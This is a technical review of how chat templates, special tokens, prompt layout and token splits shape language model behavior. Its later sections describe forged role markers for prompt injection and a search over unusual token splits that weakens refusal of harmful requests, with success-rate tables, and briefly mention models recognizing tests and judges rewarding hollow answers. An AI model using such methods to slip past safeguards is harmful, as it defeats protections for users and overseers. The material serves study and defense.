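# Formatting Tokens and Structural Cues as Hidden Levers on Language Model Behavior

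## How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and each has its own number. When a person chats with an assistant built on such a model, software joins the whole conversation into a single sequence and inserts markers that show where each message begins and ends and who sent it. These markers, together with the tags, punctuation and layout inside the messages, make up the structure of the input, as opposed to its content. The wrong markers can cause a model to fail a question it would otherwise answer correctly, and text that imitates a marker can have some of the influence of a real one.

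*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that a person sees distinct turns on the screen, while the model receives one unbroken string that joins the operator's instructions, the user's words, the output of other programs, and the model's own earlier replies and reasoning. People easily tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two arrive by different routes, but a model receives everything by the same route. Anyone who can edit the string can therefore change everything the model has to go on, apart from what training has stored in its weights. If a turn is deleted, the model has no record of that exchange.

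### From a list of messages to a list of numbers

The guide that OpenAI (2025) published for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, contains a short exchange about the weather. Three of its messages show the whole process. A system message states the model's identity, the date and how much reasoning to do. A user message asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. A tool message, which a weather program produced, reports sunshine and a temperature of 20. (The full exchange also includes a developer message that describes the weather program, and the model's own request to run it.)

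At this stage the conversation is a list of messages, each with a role field that labels the message's source and a content field. Nothing a user types into the content field can change the role field.

A chat template, a rule or small program that comes with the model, then turns the list into one string. In OpenAI's harmony format, the template writes every message in the same pattern: a marker that opens the message, a header with the role, a marker that closes the header, the content, and a marker that ends the message. For the tool result, the header gives the name of the weather function instead of a general label and adds that the message is for the assistant. There is no space between one message and the next.

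A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens and replaces each one with its number. Ordinary words get numbers from the general vocabulary. The markers are special tokens, with reserved numbers that only software should insert. Harmony has seven:

| What the special token marks | Number |
|---|---|
| A message begins | 200006 |
| The header names a channel | 200005 |
| The header names a data type for a tool call | 200003 |
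| The header ends and the content begins | 200008 |
| The message ends | 200007 |
| The model has called a tool, so generation stops | 200012 |
| The model has finished its answer, so generation stops | 200002 |

After the tool result, the template adds one more opening marker and the word "assistant", then stops. This unfinished message prompts the model to reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for open models, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, and without the opening of an assistant turn it may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Some models, such as Llama, do not need the extra tokens. Software can also write the first words of the reply, called a prefill. For example, it can supply the opening characters of a data record so that the model completes the record and adds no chat around it.

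OpenAI lists the token numbers for one continuation, in which the model answers the question "What is 2 + 2?". Seven of the 36 tokens are special tokens. The model names the channel "analysis", writes a line of reasoning, ends that message, opens another for the assistant, names its channel "final" and gives the answer. The word "assistant" (number 173781) and the channel names are ordinary tokens, and only their position after a special token marks them as labels. The digit 2 is number 17 in both the reasoning and the answer. A token in the middle of a message therefore does not itself show which role it belongs to, and the model can infer the role only from the rest of the stream.

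Before the next turn, the software replaces the final stop marker in the record with an ordinary end-of-message marker. It also usually drops the reasoning that led to a finished answer, but keeps the reasoning when the model has called a tool and still needs it to continue.

### One marker, two encodings

The text of a marker can reach the model as one special token or as several ordinary tokens. Simon Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokenizer turns the marker that opens an assistant turn into a single special token, number 32001. With one setting changed, it turns the same text into six ordinary tokens (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958), which represent the marker's punctuation and the word "assistant" in two pieces.

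Both versions look the same to a human reader. Decoding looks up the characters for each token number and joins them together. Token 32001 decodes to the complete marker, and the six ordinary tokens decode to pieces that spell out the same marker, so a reader can't tell from a log of the conversation which version the model received. The model's input differs, because each token enters the model as its own vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and the special token has a vector that the six ordinary ones do not share. Only experiments can show how much of the marker's effect remains when it is split into ordinary tokens.

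Whoever runs the tokenizer chooses between the two encodings, and the person who typed the text has no say. In a hosted service, the tokenizer runs on the provider's server. Hugging Face's library has offered the choice since August 2023, as a parameter in the code that calls the tokenizer. Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the careless default to SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and the software runs it. The comparison is fair because if a program joins markers and messages into one string before tokenizing it, nothing in the string shows which markers came from the template and which from a user. Willison expected the library's own template function to handle this correctly, but wanted confirmation.

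### Roles, privilege and attacks

A role identifies the source of a message, and AI companies also rank the roles. A role's privilege is the authority that a company wants its model to give to instructions in that role. OpenAI (2025) ranked system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages, in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text in any message had no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction granted them some. If the developer of a weather app tells the model to discuss only the weather and a user asks for a love poem, the model should keep to the weather because the developer's instruction has the higher privilege.

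OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, including on October 29, 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The October 2026 text includes an updated chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The change may be modest, since Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the revisions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

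In most writing on language models, the system prompt holds the instructions of whoever built the application. OpenAI now puts those instructions in the developer message and reserves system messages for itself.

Role labels are also reliable only if the sender is honest, because software outside the model sets the role of every incoming message. OpenAI, for example, lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote. When a developer connects to the model directly, the model also cannot detect whether there is a separate end user.

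Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. If the weather program takes its forecast from a web page, someone could hide a sentence in that page telling the assistant to send the user to a fraudulent site. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) contains a similar case and advises developers to put untrusted data in a format such as JSON or XML. These formats require software to rewrite certain characters in the data, which makes it harder for malicious text to end the block that contains it and appear to be the developer's words. Without such formatting, according to OpenAI, it could be "extremely difficult" for a model to tell untrusted data from the developer's words.

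A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses a request for help with making a bomb as its example of a rule that users cannot override. A user who gets the instructions anyway, say by presenting the request as a scene from a novel, has jailbroken the model. The user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection.

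Researchers usually score both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. If a hidden instruction works on 30 out of 200 web pages, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on the attacks tested as much as on the model, so a low rate on an old set of attacks is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that it had trained a separate model to look for new weaknesses.

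### From plain labels to separate channels

In early chat prompts, developers marked the speakers in plain text, writing "Human:" before the question and "Assistant:" where the model should continue. Anthropic still used these labels in November 2023, when it added system prompts to Claude 2.1. The system prompt was whatever came before the first "Human:", a label anyone could type. Willison (2023), in *Claude*, saw this reliance on delimiter phrases (ordinary text that separates the parts of a prompt) as a serious warning sign for prompt injection, but added that OpenAI's tidier message fields also end up as a single stream of tokens. OpenAI had by then moved to special tokens. In March 2023, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced Chat Markup Language (ChatML), in which every message has a header that names its source. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec listed a separate role for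 tools, and its 2025 harmony format put the model's reasoning in a separate channel. Hugging Face's guide describes similar reasoning fields for the Qwen and Gemma models.

OpenAI knew about the encoding problem when it designed ChatML. In its preferred form, a ChatML document is a list that stores special tokens as separate objects from the text, so that typed characters cannot turn into a marker. OpenAI called the flat alternative the "unsafe raw string" format and warned that it allowed injections. It also hoped that marking which instructions came from the developer and which from the user would help to "mitigate and eventually solve" the problem. That depended on further training, because by OpenAI's own account its models had been trained on only a few system messages and paid much more attention to examples in user messages. For a while, outside developers could write raw ChatML. Microsoft's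 *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* describes this option for a single version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Microsoft retired from standard deployment in February 2025.

### Three effects of a cue

A structural cue can change how well a model does a task, switch on a behavior learned in training, or make the model treat a piece of text as authoritative. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

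Developers are most familiar with the effect on performance. Hugging Face's guide compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the other uses a marker that names each speaker. According to the guide, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, even on the same question. *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for the popular benchmarking tool lm-evaluation-harness, describes separate settings for the layout inside a message and the markers around it. One setting arranges the question, the answer choices and the request for an answer, and the other wraps the result in the model's own template. A researcher can therefore vary the layout while keeping the template fixed.

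The open assistant turn determines what kind of text comes next. With it, the model replies. Without it, the model may continue the user's question. Channels in gpt-oss similarly determine what kind of text the model writes. OpenAI advises developers not to show users the "analysis" channel, which contains the model's reasoning, because it did not train that reasoning to the same safety standard as the final answers.

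How much authority a piece of text has depends on whose words the model takes it to be. If "Reply only in French" appears in a developer message, the model should follow it, but if the same sentence appears in a tool result, the model should treat it as information about a web page and keep replying in English. Companies train their models to respect this difference. An attacker may try to get around it with a forged marker, which is text inside a message that imitates a role marker. The forged marker might make text with little authority pass for text with more, but it might also trigger the model's habit of continuing a reply that seems to have already begun, or disturb the format enough to weaken a refusal. The attack success rate would be the same in all of these cases, so telling them apart takes an experiment that changes the role and the marker separately.

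## Formats that change the answer but not the meaning

The same question can be laid out in many ways. One prompt might put "Passage:" before a text and "Answer:" where the reply should go, while another uses "PASSAGE -" and "ANSWER -" in the same places. A person would give the same answer to both. A format change preserves meaning if it keeps the words and their order and alters only features such as separators, spacing, capital letters or numbering style. Researchers measure the effect of such changes with the performance spread, which is a model's accuracy in its best format minus its accuracy in its worst, over a set of equivalent formats. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly in one layout and 65% in another has a spread of at least 15 points, and possibly more if other formats in the set score above 80% or below 65%.

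### A search through equivalent prompts

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that generates equivalent prompts. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar specifies which separators may follow a descriptor, what may go between two fields, and how to number a list of options. Two formats are equivalent if they follow the same rules and use the same descriptors, apart from capitalization, so replacing a descriptor with a synonym would make a different prompt.

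Running every format on every question would take too much compute, so the researchers treated the search as a bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm tries a format on a small batch of questions, updates its estimate of that format's accuracy, and tests promising formats more often. It uses half the evaluations to find the best format and half to find the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of evaluations equally among the formats gave estimates that were off by up to 4 points.

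The experiments covered 53 tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. Testing only ten random formats per task produced a median accuracy spread of 7.5 points, and the spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. In a task about stereotypes, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The larger search found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

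A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that a second format would put the other ahead by at least 2. Sclar and colleagues also looked at sequences of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily in about a third of these sequences, the same share that random ordering would give. A developer therefore can't expect to reach a good format by adjusting a prompt one detail at a time.

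### One character between examples

Many benchmarks show the model a few solved questions before the real one. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates these examples. They tried 30 delimiters, the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC-challenge (school science) and commonsense-QA. The spreads, in percentage points, were:

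| Model | MMLU | ARC-challenge | commonsense-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

Some of the largest differences in score come from changing one or two characters. On commonsense-QA, Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the delimiters and 65.0% with the question mark. GPT-4o had the widest spread on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign, but excluding the question mark and the colon reduces the spread to 17.6 points. Some of GPT-4o's low scores may also come from extraction errors, because Su and colleagues had to write a new rule to extract its answers after the standard one failed.

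These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. With a hash sign between examples, Gemma scored 49.2% on MMLU and Qwen scored 41.5%. With an exclamation mark, Qwen scored 65.0% and Gemma scored 60.2%. The models, questions and examples were the same in both tests. With a newline, the usual choice, Gemma (54.0%), Qwen (52.5%) and Llama-3.1-8B (52.0%) were almost level. Su and colleagues write that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead, but in their tables Llama-3.1-8B never comes first when all three models get the same delimiter.

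Their explanation is that a good delimiter helps the model attend to the right part of the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B had to find a key in a list and return the matching value, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter. The correct key's attention score was 25% higher with newlines than with spaces. They computed these scores by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changed, so the higher score means that the key had more influence on the answer. It does not explain why a newline would have this effect. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since newlines made up two-thirds of the delimiters in an open instruction-tuning dataset, but it does not obviously explain why the exclamation mark also did well.

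Su and colleagues tried two remedies. One, fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on randomly varied delimiters, did not help, but the choice of delimiter already made little difference to this model, which scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU with every delimiter after ordinary fine-tuning. Those scores are well above the 40% average of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the larger model scored low more because of the layout than because it lacked knowledge.

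The other remedy was to name the delimiter in a line at the top of the prompt. This raised Qwen's average on MMLU by 14.2 points and the two Llama models' averages by about 3. The spread did not reliably shrink, although Su and colleagues call the gains an improvement in robustness. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense-QA, the average rose from 29.9% to 57.8% while the spread grew from 29 points to 46.

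### How graders find the answer

Many prompts specify an answer delimiter so that a grading program can locate the answer in the model's reply. The delimiter may be a box around the result or a last line that starts with "Answer:", as in a math prompt from *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025). Scores go wrong when the program reads a different part of the reply. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the prompt specified that the answer go on its own line, but the grading program took the last option mentioned anywhere in the reply. A model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong could lose the point. This error gave a fine-tuned model a false gain of 29.8 points, which disappeared once the program read the requested line.

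In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four older models on seven benchmarks in five formats. The average spread across formats was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 points for Phi-4. Much of the spread came from replies the grading program could not read. When the prompt asked for a bare JSON object (a record with named fields), Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with a code fence, the marks that set off a block of code, and the program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of them. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which may have cut some off before they reached the answer.

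Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the reported sensitivity comes from grading. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared the usual scoring methods with scoring by a second language model. On ARC-challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with the usual scoring to 0.005 with the second model. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

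This objection applies to much of the earlier evidence. Multiple-choice evaluations usually rank the options by the probability the model gives them, without using a written answer. Sclar and colleagues used this method for most of their results, and Su and colleagues relied on probabilities for the open models they tested. Some of the spread they found might have vanished if the models had replied freely and a judge had read the replies. But Hua and colleagues varied the wording and the option labels, not the character between solved examples, so they did not test the delimiter effect itself. Their human graders also found some real variation. All 12 templates led to the same verdict for 73% of questions, and for only 52% on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark.

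Judge models are also sensitive to format. *PromptResponse* (2026) summarizes a study in which Leiter and Eger tried more than 720 prompt templates for models that score translations and summaries. Some of these models preferred certain output formats, and changing the numerical range for the score could strongly affect the rankings. Some judges can also give credit to a nearly empty answer that opens like a worked solution, which is a particular problem when their verdicts serve as a training signal.

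### What a required output format costs

Software that uses a model's reply usually needs it in a fixed format such as JSON. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, and can also enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break the format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how each affects accuracy in six open models on math, science and logic questions. Most of the loss came from the request. Asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6.

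Lee and colleagues first used a math grader that missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. This made the drop in performance look larger, so they switched to a judge model. For writing tasks, they had a judge score LaTeX documents with the markup and again with it removed. The scores barely changed, so in this case the writing had become worse and the judge was not simply reacting to the layout.

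The loss was largely avoidable. When the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. Letting the model reason before it wrote the formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. The required format probably reduced accuracy by leaving less room for visible working, since 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free ones.

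Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored about the same or slightly lower when the prompt asked for a format. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4-nano gained 7 to 14 points, apparently because the structured layout helped it work through the constraints more reliably. But constrained decoding to XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's math score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of doing the calculation.

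### Base models and their templates

The measured ability of a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained as a chat assistant, can depend almost entirely on the template. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five math benchmarks. The model averaged 38.2% when the prompt contained only the question and 26.5% with Qwen's own math template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.0% with a template from the DeepSeek-R1 project that describes a conversation and asks for reasoning and answer inside tags. On the AIME 2024 competition, however, the model scored 16.7% with Qwen's template and 0.2% with the question alone.

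The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions followed directly by their answers, so a bare question already resembled the start of documents in its training data. The Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, answered questions more often with the DeepSeek template, and without it they were more likely to continue the question.

This makes it harder to tell what later training adds. If a study starts from a template in which the model scores zero, its measured gains will include skills the model already had. Liu and colleagues found that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning (training by reward) then rebuilds.

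Recent base models show the same dependence on format when they work as agents, using tools over many steps. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports a comparison in which only the format differed. MiMo-V2.5-Base succeeded on 14.7% of attempts when the whole interaction was in JSON and on 42.0% when it was in a mixture of Markdown and XML.

### Whether current models are less sensitive

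For strong recent models and short prompts, layout now seems to change accuracy by a few points. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) compared four data formats across 11 models. Average accuracy for each format was between 72.3% and 75.4%, and the differences were not statistically significant. *Notation Matters* (2026) reports that the study had 9,649 trials and that the task was writing database queries. The spread across formats was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 12.2 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 9.8 and 20.1 for the open models.

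Format can matter again in long prompts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well five models recalled the same fictional facts written as Markdown, plain text, prose and tables. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model scored at least 98% in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other formats. Claude Sonnet 5 had a spread of 20 points at 512,000 tokens, but plain text was its best format. Part of that gap reflects willingness to answer, since in three-quarters of its wrong answers in Markdown at that length, Sonnet 5 said it had insufficient information. Each score is based on only 20 questions, asked three times.

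Eliav also gave the models lists of 10 to 160 rules to follow while writing an essay. Switching between Markdown and plain text usually changed compliance by about 2 points or less. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception when the rules came in other formats. With 80 rules, its compliance was 10.7 points lower for prose than for plain text, and 15.0 points lower for a table. Its visible reply often contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its private checking of the rules. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini.

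Size appears to help in coding tests too. In *dQwen3.5* (2026), replacing a benchmark's begin and end tags with an ordinary code fence raised the smaller models' scores by up to 6.2 points, but the gain shrank and then reversed as model size increased. But these studies mostly vary the format of data or code. None repeats the test of 30 delimiters between examples, so they can't show whether that weakness remains.

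Two templates with the same overall accuracy can also get different questions wrong, and so fail different people. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, varied the phrasing of prompts for four models and found that one template was rarely best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variation in results for individual questions came from how particular phrasings interacted with particular questions. Sadrieh traced part of the problem to training, where different phrasings of a task push many of the model's parameters in opposite directions. A method that resolves these conflicts nearly halved the variation on fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

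Some developers now vary formats during training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, was trained on all nine combinations of three ways of describing tools and three ways of calling them. A format change meant to be neutral can easily alter the content, however. Early versions of K2-Horizon's more compact formats left out or distorted parts of the tool descriptions, and fixing this raised accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 74.7% to 77.0%.

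### Layout as a sign of a test

Developers test models for harmful behavior before release, but the results are less reliable if a model recognizes the test and behaves better because of it. Some researchers look for this awareness by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations. But benchmark questions tend to share features such as lettered options and answer cues, so a probe that learns to separate them from ordinary chats may be detecting those features rather than the model's recognition of a test.

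*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used rewritten prompts to test whether linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detect the test context or just the prompt's layout. It warns that such probes can make a model seem more aware of its situation than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), summarizing what appears to be the same study, reports that ordinary probes mainly tracked format, but that a real signal of the test context remained when the training data no longer linked format to context. The experiment used only linear probes on one small model, so a larger model might recognize a test in ways this method would miss.

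## The same text cut into different tokens

The same text can be cut into tokens in more than one way, so a model's input can change without the visible edits that a change of format involves. For example, the marker in Phi-3-mini can enter the model as one special token or as six ordinary ones. Ordinary words can also be split in different ways, and in tests on small open models, splitting a harmful request in an unusual way made the models less likely to refuse it.

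### Why one word has many splits

Most current models use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text, and adds the joined pair as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The smaller pieces usually stay in the vocabulary alongside the larger ones. To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always gets the same split.

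*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses the word "tokenization" as an example. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits it into "token" and "ization". But "iza" and "tion" are also in the vocabulary, so "token", "iza" and "tion" spell the same word. The tokenizer would not produce that sequence, but anyone who can send token numbers directly to the model can use it. The tokenizer's own split is the standard (or canonical) tokenization, and any other is nonstandard.

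A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap is either cut or not, so there are at most 2^(n−1) splits. The limit is 2,048 for the 12 letters of "tokenization" and about 560 trillion for a 50-character request. The real number is lower because every piece must be in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with length. Geh and colleagues measure how far a split is from the standard one by counting the new tokens it needs. The split into "token", "iza" and "tion" has a distance of 2.

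Models see only standard splits in training, but nonstandard ones can arise without an attacker. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira et al., 2025) points out that a model gives some probability to a huge number of nonstandard token sequences when it writes. In practice it rarely produces them, according to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025).

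### Meaning and refusal under unusual splits

Geh and colleagues first tested whether models still understand text split into nonstandard tokens. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, sampled 128 splits of each question at every distance from the standard split, and checked whether the model gave the right answer the highest probability. They tested Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). Accuracy fell gradually with distance, so splits close to the standard one kept most of the meaning.

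They then took one harmful request, for malware to attack a bank, and sampled 16 splits at each distance and 32 replies to each split. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored every reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores for replies that did not refuse and gave a relevant answer. Replies to the standard split tended to score lowest. Scores kept rising with distance for OLMo 2, but for Llama 3 they rose and then fell, perhaps because the model began to lose the meaning of the request.

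Random sampling is a slow way to find splits that weaken refusal, so the researchers also ran a search over splits. They tested it on three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and MasterKey (45). GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and only replies rated 5 counted as successes. The attack success rates for the standard split and for the split the search found were:

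| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.1% → 23.7% | 5.1% → 39.4% | 9.7% → 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.6% → 6.1% | 0.1% → 1.4% | 7.4% → 11.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.3% → 10.8% | 0.9% → 9.0% | 8.5% → 13.4% |

The StrongREJECT scores also rose in all nine cases. On AdvBench, Llama 3's average went from 0.02 to 0.28, and Gemma 2's from 0.02 to 0.15.

The search did better on Llama 3 than three established jailbreak methods that add text to the request. On the other two models, at least one of those methods usually did better. Combining the approaches sometimes helped a great deal. Against OLMo 2 on AdvBench, one method that adds text succeeded 18% of the time, and 55% when the request inside it was also split unusually. On Llama 3, the combinations did worse than the unusual split alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training may have included known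 jailbreaks, in which case the added text would have made the attack easier to recognize.

Models also followed prompt injections more often when the injected command was split into tokens in an unusual way. The researchers tested this by taking harmless requests, such as one for an apple pie recipe, and appending a command to print an offensive phrase. Classifiers that guard a model can also process a text differently from the model, either because they use another tokenizer or because they respond differently to the same tokens.

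### How much ability survives

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how random splits affect performance on ordinary tasks. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its original performance with random splits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. Qwen kept 90.8% even when every character was a separate token.

The effects behind these averages varied widely between tasks. OLMo-2's accuracy on a set of harder school science questions fell from 77.0% to 39.6%, while Qwen's fell by less than 2 points. Some nonstandard splits improved accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

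The Qwen figure is also close to a best case because the benchmarks were mostly in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages. With random splits, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its performance on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. The loss was larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

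### Does safety training cover fewer splits?

The two sets of results suggest that what a model learns in pretraining carries over to unusual splits better than the safety behavior it learns afterwards does. Geh and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data. Pretraining uses so much text that the meaning of a word spreads to many of its possible splits, while safety training uses far less and may not reach them. The model would then still understand an oddly split request but be less likely to refuse it.

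But part of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the splits. Zheng and colleagues drew theirs at random, while the success rates in the table come from a search, which can also sharply reduce ordinary ability. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. Its accuracy was 94% with standard splits, about 30 points lower with random splits, and 6.1% with splits chosen to make it fail. A fair comparison would use random splits for both ability and refusal. Geh and colleagues' malware test used random splits and still found weaker refusal, but it covered only one request.

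The later training may also fail to cover unusual splits because it is narrow. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) studied model editing and unlearning, which adjust a small part of a model's weights to change or remove particular facts. Across five models and six techniques, 38.6% of nonstandard splits brought back the old answer when the standard split no longer did. No refusal was involved. When the researchers repeated one kind of edit on the splits that had escaped it, the share that escaped fell from 32% to 4% in four rounds, but the side effects on neighboring facts became 8.6 times as large. Fine-tuning also covered more splits than editing did, with side effects 5.2 times as large. All these changes came after pretraining, so timing alone can't explain why some covered more splits than others.

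The account based on scale also has trouble explaining where the ability to handle odd splits comes from. Zheng and colleagues found that base models recognize oddly split words but reply in garbled text ("I aam glade tio hear"). The ability to reply fluently appears during instruction tuning, which also comes after pretraining and also uses standard splits. So at least one behavior learned late carries over to odd splits.

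That behavior depended on how the prompt was structured. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model on instructions and replies, then gave it instructions with every character as a separate token. When a chat template separated the instruction from the reply, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words. When the two ran together without a template, 7% were. Plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels worked about as well as the chat template, so the boundary had to be marked, but not with special tokens. Refusal may carry over less well because it depends on recognizing what is being requested, while a fluent reply is appropriate after almost any instruction. Neither study tested this.

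Another possibility is that the model reacts to what looks like bad spelling. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B pairs of words, one misspelled and the other spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The instruction-tuned model chose correctly 56% of the time, little better than guessing. If models confuse unusual splits with typing errors, real typing errors in a request might weaken refusal in the same way. Geh and colleagues did not include misspelled requests in their comparison, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

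The evidence supports only the conclusion that safety training on standard token splits does not fully protect against other splits, at least in small models from 2024. To test whether the timing of that training matters, researchers would have to give copies of one model the same safety examples at different stages of training, then compare how often the copies refuse under the same random splits.

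### Ways to limit the problem

The simplest defense is to turn the incoming tokens back into text and tokenize that text again, which replaces any unusual split with the standard one. Geh and colleagues object that this can lose information, because some different tokens stand for the same text. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's. The loss may matter to a developer who needs exact control over the tokens, but it doesn't let an attacker choose the split. The software also has to distinguish real role markers from typed text when it re-encodes a conversation. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) proposes a tokenizer that keeps reserved token numbers out of user text.

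A hosted service that accepts only strings gets the same protection without an extra step, because the provider's tokenizer always produces the standard split. An attacker can still change the tokens by adding spaces or spelling errors, but this also changes the text, which a filter or a human reviewer can detect.

Because of this limit, an attack success rate measured with direct access to the tokens can overstate the risk to a hosted service. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing jailbreaks, addresses attacks that search over token numbers and can end up with sequences that no text would produce. Older tools tokenized the attacker's added text separately and missed merges with the text next to it. Checking the whole conversation caught 2% more impossible sequences, and the problem affected 94% of the 3,000 attack runs tested.

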